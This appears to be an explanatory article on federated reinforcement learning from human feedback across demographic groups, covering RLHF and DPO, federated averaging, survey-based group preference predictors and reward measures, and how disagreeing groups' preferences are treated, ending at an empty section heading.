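# Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback across demographic groups

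## Training on human preferences and training across clients

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback combines two techniques that were developed separately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of a language model's answers into a training signal. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in a central store. Researchers have recently applied the combination to demographic groups. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, each participant in the training represents a group defined by a characteristic such as age, region or political leaning.

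### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text in the style of the web pages it was trained on. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through later stages of training, including RLHF, answers in two sentences and stops.

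The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, adjusting it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

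The link between people's choices and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The terms r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, a person has a 50% chance of picking a. The chance rises to 73% if a leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes nothing. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average.

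In the last step the policy π is trained to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a question, y an answer drawn from the policy, and π_ref the policy as it stood before this step began. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. This penalty already appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models. It matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those that people compared, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023); the penalty keeps the policy in that territory and also stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

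The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples a batch of outputs from the current policy and, in several small steps, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. Its objective gives no extra reward for moving the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy.

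Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The original tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, no influential model used DPO for some months, but it spread quickly once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

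The later stages of training now combine RLHF and related methods with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. The correct answer to a mathematical problem is the same in every country, but preference training deals with tone, format, caution and the handling of contested questions, where it matters who compared the responses.

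### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with mobile phones in mind, where what people type is the best available data for training a keyboard to predict the next word but includes passwords and private messages. In their scheme, each phone, or client, keeps its data, computes an update to the shared model and sends only that update to a coordinating server.

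The aim is to find the parameters θ of a shared model that minimise

F(θ) = Σ p_g F_g(θ)

where F_g is the average loss on the data of client g, and the weights p_g add up to one. McMahan and colleagues set each weight to the client's share of all the training examples, which makes F identical to the loss on the pooled data. That is a natural choice for typing. If the clients are groups of people, however, it gives the most influence to the group that happened to supply the most ratings, so whoever sets the weights is already deciding whose preferences count for how much.

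Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model θ_t. Each client starts from that copy and takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data,

θ_g ← θ_g − η ∇F_g(θ_g)

with η the size of a step. The server then replaces the shared model with the weighted average of the returned copies,

θ_{t+1} = Σ p_g θ_g

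and the next round begins. If every client takes part and takes exactly one step on all of its data, the result is the same as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Taking more steps between averagings saves communication, which is the scarce resource when the clients are phones: in the Google experiments it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also breaks the equivalence, because a client that trains alone for a while moves towards its own optimum, an effect known as client drift.

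Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed poorly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore starts every round from a common model. Both sets of images were random samples from one collection, so the test provides little evidence about clients whose data conflict.

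Federated learning has since come to cover two settings, which the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts. In the cross-device setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other devices, as with Google's Gboard keyboard. A typical round uses between 50 and 5,000 devices, of which 5% or more drop out, and most devices take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100. They are nearly always reachable, the server can address each one individually, and each can keep information from one round to the next. A demographic group that acts as one client fits the cross-silo setting much better, so the server can keep a record of how well the model has served each group so far. It could not do this with anonymous phones that take part only once.

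### Why researchers joined the two

One reason to train across clients is that preference data is sensitive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, point out that a record of what someone asked a chatbot and which reply they preferred is highly private, that most users would not share it, and that European and Californian privacy law may forbid training on it without explicit consent. They describe their work as the first to use federated learning to collect preferences for RLHF. In their basic method, each client uses its own comparisons, which never leave the client, to train a small "binary selector", a model that picks the better of two answers. The server combines the selectors by FedAvg, uses the combined selector to label pairs of answers from its own language model, and trains that model on the labels with DPO.

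The other reason is that the pool of raters is narrow. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, just over half identified as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Over 96% of the material was in English. To save money, OpenAI gave most comparisons to a single contractor, so the data contain little record of where people differed. When OpenAI did measure agreement between contractors, it was about 73%. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or near-ties. The paper nevertheless concludes that no one can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once, and it suggests models that developers could adapt to particular groups.

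Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) give both reasons in *Vision Paper*. They write that a clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may carry details of a patient, and that a lawyer's may reflect privileged deliberation. They also argue that central recruitment tends to favour places where raters are easy to hire and supervise, whereas a federated system could let a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh contribute without handing over its data. They add that the cost and organisational work of central annotation grow faster than its coverage.

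The legal part of this argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as the paper partly concedes. Whether a system complies depends on consent, contracts and jurisdiction, and central collection can sometimes meet the rules too. Leaving data in place also does not guarantee much privacy by itself. McMahan and colleagues noted at the outset that the benefit depends on what an update contains, and that for a simple model of word counts the update reveals exactly which words a person typed. Federated learning removes one obstacle to representation, the need to surrender data, but the Kenyan hospital still has to find people to do the rating and someone to run the software.

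The computing burden, at least, has become lighter. A client that had to train and transmit a whole language model would need a data centre. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains only small added matrices, called adapters. For GPT-3, this reduced trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Jiang and colleagues put the resulting traffic for a model of 7 billion parameters at some hundreds of megabytes per round. In Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *APPA* (2026), the clients do no training, because the policy stays on the server and each group returns only scores for the policy's answers.

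None of this settles what the shared model should do when people want different answers to the same question. Suppose one group always prefers answer a, another always prefers answer b, and the first group supplies 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these data best when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.6, which puts a ahead by about 0.4 points. The reward would be the same if everyone chose a 60% of the time. If the policy initially gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the exact solution behind DPO chooses a about 98% of the time. The group that prefers b supplied 40% of the comparisons but sees its preferred answer only about 2% of the time.

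Federated training does not help here, since the weighted sum F has the same minimum as the loss on the pooled data. Changing the weights only changes how often each group gets the wrong answer. With equal weights for the two groups, the best-fitting reward model gives a and b the same reward, so the policy stays where it began and gives each group the wrong answer half the time. The shared reward model fits neither group's firm preference. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a single global evaluator may be wrong for every client, and this is a small example. More data, more rounds or a better optimiser would not change the result, because the groups disagree about what a good answer is.

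## How a demographic group acts as a client and returns a reward

Giving each group its own evaluator can keep disagreement between groups visible. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, each group scores the policy's answers separately, so the server receives one reward per group instead of the single compromise a pooled reward model would supply. All groups still share one policy, and the server must merge the rewards before training, but it uses an explicit formula that someone has to choose and can change.

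### The training loop

The policy's task in this loop is to predict how people answer survey questions. The server begins with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and fine-tunes it on the question format. In *APPA*, the later version of the system, Srewa and colleagues used the most common answer across all groups as the label at this stage, so the policy enters reinforcement learning with a tilt towards the majority. Training then repeats five steps:

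1. The policy answers a batch of multiple-choice questions. One asks about Germany's influence in the EU, and the options are too much, too little, about the right amount, and don't know. The policy outputs a probability for each option, in a line such as "0.65,0.20,0.10,0.05".
2. The server sends the questions with the policy's answers to every group. This batch is the rollout.
3. Each group runs a preference predictor, a small model that estimates how the group's members would divide among the options. As a guide, the predictor receives a few of the group's own survey results.
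4. The group measures how close the policy's probabilities come to the predicted ones, turns the closeness into a reward for each answer, and returns the rewards.
5. The server combines the groups' rewards for each answer into one number and updates the policy with PPO.

In a variant of the task, the policy ranks the options from most to least popular and the groups score the ranking.

The prompt requires higher numbers for options that "a typical group" would choose, and it never names a group. The policy therefore cannot tailor its answer to each country, so Nigeria and Germany score the same answer.

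Training requires little data transfer. The groups exchange model parameters with the server only beforehand, when they train the predictor together.

| Stage | Server sends | Group returns | Stays with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the predictor, once | The predictor's current parameters | Its updated parameters | Survey data |
| Scoring, for every batch | Questions and the policy's answers | One reward per answer | Survey data and predicted shares |

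For a batch of 96 answers, the size used in *APPA*, each group returns 96 numbers. The server combines these rewards and updates the policy without further communication with the groups. Srewa and colleagues only simulated this exchange, running each experiment on a single machine with one graphics processor and using existing public surveys. The experiments show how the rewards change the policy, but they provide no evidence on slow or absent clients, or on how much the rewards reveal.

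### The surveys behind the groups

The country data come from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question and country, the dataset gives the share of respondents who chose each option. These shares can differ greatly between countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of American respondents chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

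Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 1,498 questions in 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. They computed the answers of 60 groups within the United States, defined by traits such as party, religion, income and age, and used Pew's weights to correct for over- and under-sampling. Most of the answer options have a natural order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", unlike many options in the country data.

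Both teams built their datasets to find out whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that the answers of one of the company's models were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They also tried naming a country in the prompt, and in one case the answer was closer to a stereotype than to the survey result. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer that only about 31% of Russian respondents gave.

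The loop needs a predictor partly for this reason and partly because the surveys have gaps. Srewa and colleagues note that each country answered only some of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, so for many pairs of country and question there is no true distribution to compare the policy with.

### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

The predictor's design comes from *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). The predictor takes a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of a question together with one of its options, and y is the share of the group that chose that option. A question with four options gives four pairs. To obtain x, Zhao and colleagues ran the text through an existing language model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and averaged the model's internal representations over all the words.

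Training works like a fill-in exercise. The procedure picks a group at random and splits its n pairs into m context samples, for which the predictor sees both x and y, and n − m target samples, for which it sees only x. All the options of a question go to the same side of the split. The predictor, with parameters θ, has to supply the missing shares, and training maximises

E[ Σ_{i=m+1…n} log p_θ(y_i | x_1, y_1, …, x_m, y_m, x_i) ]

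where the expectation runs over groups and split sizes. In other words, training makes the true shares as probable as possible given the context. A final softmax step makes the predicted shares for each question add up to one.

Because the group changes from step to step, the predictor has to learn how a few of a group's answers relate to its other answers, rather than memorise one population. After training, it can take examples from a group that was not in the training data and predict that group's other answers without changing its parameters. In the experiments, m varied between 10 and 100.

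The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but it has only six layers. Zhao and colleagues removed the signals that encode the order of inputs, because the order of survey examples carries no meaning. They also let each target use information only from the context samples, so that one guess cannot influence another.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictor on 14 countries and on 22 American groups, using 500 questions on which the American groups often disagreed. With 15 or 20 examples per group, its predictions for unseen American groups scored 7.1% higher than those of the best alternative, which fine-tuned a whole language model to learn from examples in the same way. For the countries, its lead over the second-best method was 8.4%. Training a separate reward model on each group's examples worked less well than fine-tuning the language model on them, which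 they attribute to possible overfitting. The practical argument for training one predictor across many groups is that a single group rarely supplies enough data to train a good reward model of its own.

Zhao and colleagues also tested adding a description of the group, such as its region or religion, to the predictor's input. The score fell from 0.946 to 0.926 in the setting with the most training groups. They suspect that the network is too small to hold the world knowledge needed to use such a description. The version that works best is given no description of the group and relies only on the pattern of its answers.

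### Training the predictor without pooling the surveys

Zhao and colleagues trained their predictor on all the groups' data in one place. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses the same network and loss but trains the predictor with FedAvg. Each country acts as a client and trains for six local epochs per round. The average weights each country by the size of its dataset, so countries with results for more questions have more influence.

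When training ends, every group receives the same predictor, which stays fixed during the loop. Nigeria's client differs from Germany's in the examples it supplies as context. The predictor is small, but preparing its inputs takes compute. In *PluralLLM*, each country's data first had to pass through Alpaca, a model more than twice the size of any policy in the later experiments. A client has to do this only once for each question, because the questions and options are fixed.

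Srewa and colleagues used the Pew global survey and the same countries as Zhao and colleagues. They trained the predictor on a random 60% of the countries and kept the other 40% for evaluation. The federated version ran for 1,300 rounds, and every training country took part in each round. They compared it with 1,300 epochs of central training, in which they trained the predictor on one country after another. They averaged all results over four runs with different random seeds.

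On the evaluation countries, the federated predictor's alignment score was about 4% higher than the centrally trained predictor's, and the two predictors' scores varied about equally across countries. The federated predictor's training loss came within the chosen margin of its final value at round 634, while the centrally trained predictor's did so at epoch 1,180. *PluralLLM* derives its headline result of 46% faster convergence from these two numbers.

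The 46% figure compares rounds with epochs, and a round involves more computation than an epoch. By round 634, each country had completed 634 × 6 = 3,804 local epochs, over three times the 1,180 passes that central training made through each country's data. The countries can train in parallel, so the federated run might still take less time. But it needed more computation, and the two methods can't be compared on communication rounds because central training needs none once the data are in one place. Each run's convergence point also depends on its own final loss, so 634 and 1,180 do not correspond to the same level of accuracy.

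The same imbalance casts doubt on the 4% improvement. Over the full 1,300 rounds, the federated predictor had 7,800 local epochs per country, six times as many as the central one, and the extra training may explain its better score. *PluralLLM* does not report a comparison with equal computation. Its formula for the alignment score also omits a step. It gives the distance between two distributions, so a higher score would be worse. Zhao and colleagues subtract that distance from one, and the reported improvement makes sense only under their definition. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that six local epochs between averagings did no visible harm to a small predictor when the clients were a handful of countries answering largely the same questions.

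The loop has no other data to check the predictions against. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues use the predicted shares in place of the real ones in both training and the final evaluation. A policy can therefore earn a high score from a group by agreeing with a wrong prediction about it, and the evaluation would not reveal the mistake. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) gives reason to take this risk seriously. It finds that models that fill in missing votes on public consultation platforms can substantially distort the preferences of particular sociodemographic groups even when their overall accuracy is high.

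### From two distributions to one reward

The group now has two distributions over the same K options, the policy's p and the predicted q. *APPA* converts them into a reward between 0 and 1 in several ways.

The Wasserstein reward suits ordered options. It is

r = 1 − W₁(p, q)/(K − 1)

where W₁ is the least work needed to turn p into q, counting the amount of probability moved times the number of places it moves. Dividing by K − 1, the greatest possible distance, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues explain why the order should count. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is badly wrong. A measure that ignores order would rate the two models the same.

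The Jensen-Shannon reward is the main one for the country data, where options often have no order. It compares each distribution with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

r = 1 − [½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)]

The term in brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Durmus et al. and Zhao et al. use its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives lower scores for the same disagreement.

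The cosine reward treats p and q as arrows and measures the angle between them:

r = ½ (1 + p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖))

Probabilities are never negative, so this reward cannot fall below 0.5, even if the policy assigns all its probability to an option that nobody in the group chose.

The Borda reward compares the policy's ranking of K options with the group's. It gives K points if both rank the same option first, K − 1 points if both rank the same option second, and so on down to one point for last place. It then divides the sum by the maximum, K(K + 1)/2.

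Suppose a question has three ordered options, the policy outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and three groups score this answer. The Borda column ranks the options in each distribution by probability.

| Group | Predicted shares | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Cosine | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Group 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
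| Group 3 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

To match Group 1, the policy would have to move 0.1 of its probability by one place, from the middle option to the last. The work is 0.1, and dividing it by K − 1 = 2 gives a reward of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Matching Group 2 would require moving 0.1 by two places, so the reward is 0.90. Matching Group 3 would require moving 0.3 from the first option to the last, so the work is 0.6 and the reward is 0.70.

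Group 3 has the lowest reward on all four measures, but how low depends on the measure. Its Jensen-Shannon reward is 0.90 and would be 0.69 if the formula used the distance instead of the divergence. The best-served group also depends on the measure. Group 1 has the highest Wasserstein reward, while Group 2 has a perfect Borda score because it ranks the options exactly as the policy does. The Borda reward is erratic with so few options because it counts only exact matches of position. If a group ranks the options A, B, C, the reversed ranking C, B, A earns 0.33 because B is still second, but B, C, A earns 0.

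The choice of measure thus affects which group appears to need help, even before the server combines the scores. The direction of the scale matters too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* defines its Wasserstein reward as the normalised distance, so lower is better. On that scale the three groups return 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and a server that picks the minimum would select the group that is already best off, unless it reversed the sign first. *APPA* avoids this problem by subtracting the distance from one.

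*APPA* also includes format in the reward, because early in the work the policy often produced the wrong number of values, or probabilities that did not add up to one. It gives the group's reward a weight of 0.85 and a score for correct format a weight of 0.15, with zero for an answer that the software could not read. If the format is right, the Wasserstein rewards in the example become 0.96, 0.92 and 0.75. This narrows the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.25 to 0.21 without making anyone better off.

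### What clients send in other designs

In preference training, the main alternatives to sending scores are for clients to share a reward model or the policy itself. *Federated Agent Optimization* classifies federated methods by the component that clients share.

If clients send reward models, the server can evaluate as many answers as it likes without contacting them again. Wu and colleagues' selectors, which the server averages, are an example, but averaging again produces a single evaluator for everybody. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to avoid this by adding a second stage. The clients first train a shared reward model on their pairwise comparisons, then each fine-tunes it on its own data without further communication, which gives each client a personal evaluator. Zhao and colleagues' predictor achieves a similar result by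 taking examples as input, with no local training.

If clients send policies, as in the FedRLHF framework, each client runs its own reinforcement learning and shares the resulting updates. Feedback and reward stay local, but every client needs the hardware to train a language model. In the scoring design, a client only has to run its evaluator, but the client must be available for every batch.

The most similar published design to the scoring design is in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which works with models that take both images and text. Each client trains a reward model on its own comparisons. In the February 2026 version, every client downloaded all the reward models, but in the May version each client keeps its own and returns only scores while the policy trains. Separately trained reward models have different zeros and scales, so each client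 subtracts its average training score and divides by the standard deviation before returning a score. The survey loop does not need this step, because every group applies the same formula to probabilities.

Lu and colleagues also do not have every client score every answer. For each answer, a small network called the router picks the one client whose reward model seems most relevant. Before the policy's training starts, the clients jointly train the router by FedAvg to predict which client's data an example came from, sending their updates to its parameters to the server. That is sensible if one client specialises in medical images and another in road scenes. It would work poorly for demographic groups, which hold different views on the same questions. Nothing in a question about Germany's influence in the EU indicates whether Nigerians or Canadians should judge the answer, and any group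 the router did not pick would have no say. Srewa and colleagues have every group score every answer, which requires more traffic but gives the server the whole pattern of disagreement.

### Surveys in place of live feedback

In the survey loop, the reward measures how well the policy predicts the distribution of answers that people gave a pollster, often years earlier. Nobody reads the policy's own answers, whereas in ordinary RLHF a person compares two responses and picks the better one. Someone who thinks a strong economy matters more than democracy may still want a chatbot to set out both sides or give no opinion, but the survey doesn't record that preference.

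The substitution has clear advantages for research because survey organisations draw careful samples and publish results by group, and a computer can score millions of answers without using people's time. But Santurkar and colleagues warned about training on the match with public opinion as a reward. They described OpinionQA as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They added that an exact match may be undesirable, and that a close match with some groups could mean reproducing racist views.

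Surveys also restrict the training to multiple-choice questions, and Zhao and colleagues add that all their data were in English, even for countries where most people speak another language. They describe how the predictor could handle free text. A group would supply examples in which its members had compared two responses, or rated one from 1 to 7, and the predictor would estimate how they would judge a new response. This would make the loop much more like the RLHF that developers use, but each group would first have to find people to read and rate the answers.

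## What it means for clients' preferences to be non-identical

Two groups that give different rewards to the same answer disagree about what a good answer is. Clients in federated learning can also differ without disagreeing. Researchers call clients' data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) in both cases, since the term covers any data not drawn from one common distribution. Some of these differences only make training harder, but others mean that no single model could suit everyone.

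### Five kinds of difference

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues describe each client i by a distribution P_i(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. In preference data, x can be a question with two possible answers, and y the answer that a person chose. The distribution factors in two ways:

P_i(x, y) = P_i(y|x) · P_i(x) = P_i(x|y) · P_i(y)

Any of the four factors can vary between clients, and so can the amount of data.

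| Kind | What differs | Example with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Feature skew | The inputs | One group asks about farming and another about tax, but both would choose the same answer to any given question |
| Label skew | How common each label is | One group gives a thumbs up to 80% of answers and another to 40%, though the approved answers look alike in both groups |
| Same label, different features | The inputs that go with a label | Both groups approve half their answers, but one group's approved answers are mostly recipes and the other's are mostly computer code |
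| Same features, different label | The label that goes with an input | Offered the same two replies, one group usually picks the blunt one and the other the diplomatic one |
| Quantity skew | The amount of data | One group supplies 10,000 comparisons and another 500 |

Demographic groups disagree mainly by giving different labels to the same features. In the survey loop, x is a question, y is an option, and a group's survey shares are its P_i(y|x). Every group scores answers to the same questions, and the shares differ. There is also feature and quantity skew, because each country answered only some of the questions, but this skew does not cause the disagreement. Many papers use "concept shift" to mean different labels for the same features, but *FLUX* (2025) also uses it to mean the same label with different features, so "preference disagreement" is a clearer term.

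Label skew hardly arises when people compare two answers, because the label records only whether the person chose the first or the second, and the order is arbitrary. Wu and colleagues enter every comparison in both orders, so the two labels are equally common for every client. Label skew occurs only when people give ratings, such as thumbs up or down.

The kinds also overlap, as *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of 235 papers, shows with Bayes' theorem. Suppose that in both groups of the thumbs-up example, one type of answer makes up 50% of the approved answers and 25% of the rejected ones. The group that approves 80% of answers overall then approves 89% of this type, while the group that approves 40% overall approves 57% of it. The difference in label frequencies thus leads to a difference in how the groups label the same type of answer. This does not happen when the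 input determines the label. For example, if 80% of one client's photographs and 30% of another's show cats, the two clients would still label any given photograph the same way.

### What the literature has studied

Much of the federated learning literature deals with cases like the cat photographs. Kairouz and colleagues noted in 2019 that most experiments on artificial non-IID data used label skew. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark with six ways of splitting a dataset among clients. It leaves out conflicting labels as "not applicable in most FL studies", because most studies assume that all clients share one relation between inputs and labels.

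*Non-IID data in Federated Learning* likewise finds that label skew is the most studied kind. Its formal definitions allow P(y|x) to vary, but the subtype of label skew closest to conflicting preferences is "noisy labels" (2–3%), which it treats as mistakes. Guo, Tang and Lin (2023), in *FedRC*, also describe conflicting labels as little explored. Even *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) lists only quantity, label and feature skew. Work on language models has begun to separate differences in inputs from differences in preferences. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, traces differences between clients to their inputs in image tasks, and to both inputs and preferences in reward modelling.

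In *Is Non-IID Data a Threat in Federated Online Learning to Rank?*, an early direct comparison from web search, Wang and Zuccon (2022) trained a shared ranking model on simulated clicks from four clients. Each of the 200 queries had four possible intents, one for each client, so the clients clicked on different documents for the same query. With a linear ranker and error-free clicks, the cumulative quality score of the results shown during training was 649, compared with 1,002 without the conflict. Two standard methods for non-IID clients closed little or none of the gap. Differences in clicking habits or in the number of queries had no significant effect.

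The size of that drop is hard to interpret because the task was probably easier in the comparison condition. There, a document counted as relevant if it suited any of the four intents, so the ranker had more relevant documents to find. The experiment supports the view that conflicting preferences do more damage than unequal amounts of data, but it does not reliably estimate how much more.

### When one model can suit every client

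Suppose a model gives each label a probability q(y|x), and a client's loss is −log q(y|x), averaged over its data. At any input x, client i's loss is lowest when q(y|x) equals P_i(y|x). If all clients have the same P(y|x), the same q is best for all of them, even if they ask very different questions. A sufficiently flexible model can learn the right probabilities for each question without raising one client's loss to lower another's. A small model or uneven data may still force a compromise, and client drift can slow training.

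If two clients' label probabilities differ at the same x, no q is best for both. The weighted loss that federated learning minimises is then lowest at an average of the clients' probabilities:

q*(y|x) = Σ w_i(x) P_i(y|x), with w_i(x) = p_i P_i(x) / Σ_j p_j P_j(x)

Here p_i is the overall weight of client i. The formula gives a client more influence over the questions that it asks more often. Compared with giving each client its own model, the extra loss at x is

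Σ w_i(x) · KL(P_i(·|x) ‖ q*(·|x))

This is zero only if all clients that ask x have the same label probabilities for x. Preference disagreement means that clients' label probabilities differ for at least one input they share.

A model can avoid the compromise if its input identifies the client. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests, among others, a reward model that receives a user ID at the start of the prompt. The same question from two users then becomes two different inputs, and the labels no longer conflict. Sometimes the question itself identifies the group. If one group writes in Swahili and another in German, a shared model can learn a different answer for each. Whether labels conflict therefore depends partly on what the input contains. The policy in the survey loop lacks this information because its prompt never names a group.

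The server cannot tell from the questions alone whether clients disagree. *FLUX* calls such conflicts "invisible to feature-only statistics". So a new client has to supply some labels before the server can tell which clients share its preferences.

### A worked example

Two groups compare answers A and B to the same question. Group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons and picks A 90% of the time. Group 2 supplies the other 40% and picks A 20% of the time. Overall, people pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons learns this probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability P corresponds to a reward gap r(A) − r(B) of log(P/(1 − P)).

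| | Probability of picking A | Reward gap | Extra loss from the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 alone | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Group 2 alone | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.37 |
| Pooled model | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.27 on average |

The pooled model's loss cannot fall below 0.664 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per comparison. Training a separate model for each group would lower this minimum to an average of 0.395 nats, which is not zero because neither group always makes the same choice. The difference of about 0.27 nats is the extra loss from sharing one model, and more training cannot remove it. Group 2 has more of this extra loss per comparison because the pooled probability is further from its own.

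Equal weights would change the pooled probability to 0.55 and the reward gap to 0.20. The average extra loss would then be about 0.28 nats, slightly more than before.

Training a policy on the pooled reward again exaggerates the majority's lead. If A and B start with equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy picks A about 99% of the time, even though Group 2 prefers B in four out of five comparisons.

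### Borderline cases

Groups can prefer the same answer with different strength. Suppose that, with the same 60/40 weights, Group 1 picks A 90% of the time and Group 2 picks it 60% of the time. Their label probabilities differ, so this counts as disagreement, but pooling does little harm. The pooled model learns a probability of 0.78 for A, which adds about 0.06 nats of loss, and it ranks A first for both groups. Some tests would not detect the difference. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, for instance, counts a prediction as correct whenever the chosen answer has the higher reward, regardless of the size of the gap between the two rewards.

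Differences in the strength of preferences can still become differences in direction when answers vary in several qualities. Suppose one group gives two points for politeness and one for brevity, and another group does the reverse. They agree about any two answers that differ in only one of these qualities, but they disagree about whether a polite, long answer is better than an impolite, short one. A dataset in which paired answers differ in only one quality at a time would not show this disagreement.

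Groups that ask about different things can have different preferences even if their data contain no disagreement. If farmers ask only about crops and accountants ask only about tax, neither group has judged answers to the other's questions. One model could fit both groups' data perfectly and still serve one of them badly once both ask about a shared topic, such as subsidies.

Annotator noise can look like disagreement. If two people each pick A with probability 0.8 and choose independently, they will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though their preferences are identical under the definition above because P(y|x) is the same for both. To distinguish noise from disagreement, researchers need to ask the same people more than once or check whether a person's departures from the majority predict their later choices. Dong and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain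 repeated judgements, and they estimate that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. A client that represents many people averages out some of this noise, but it may also average out lasting differences among them.

### How benchmarks create differences between clients

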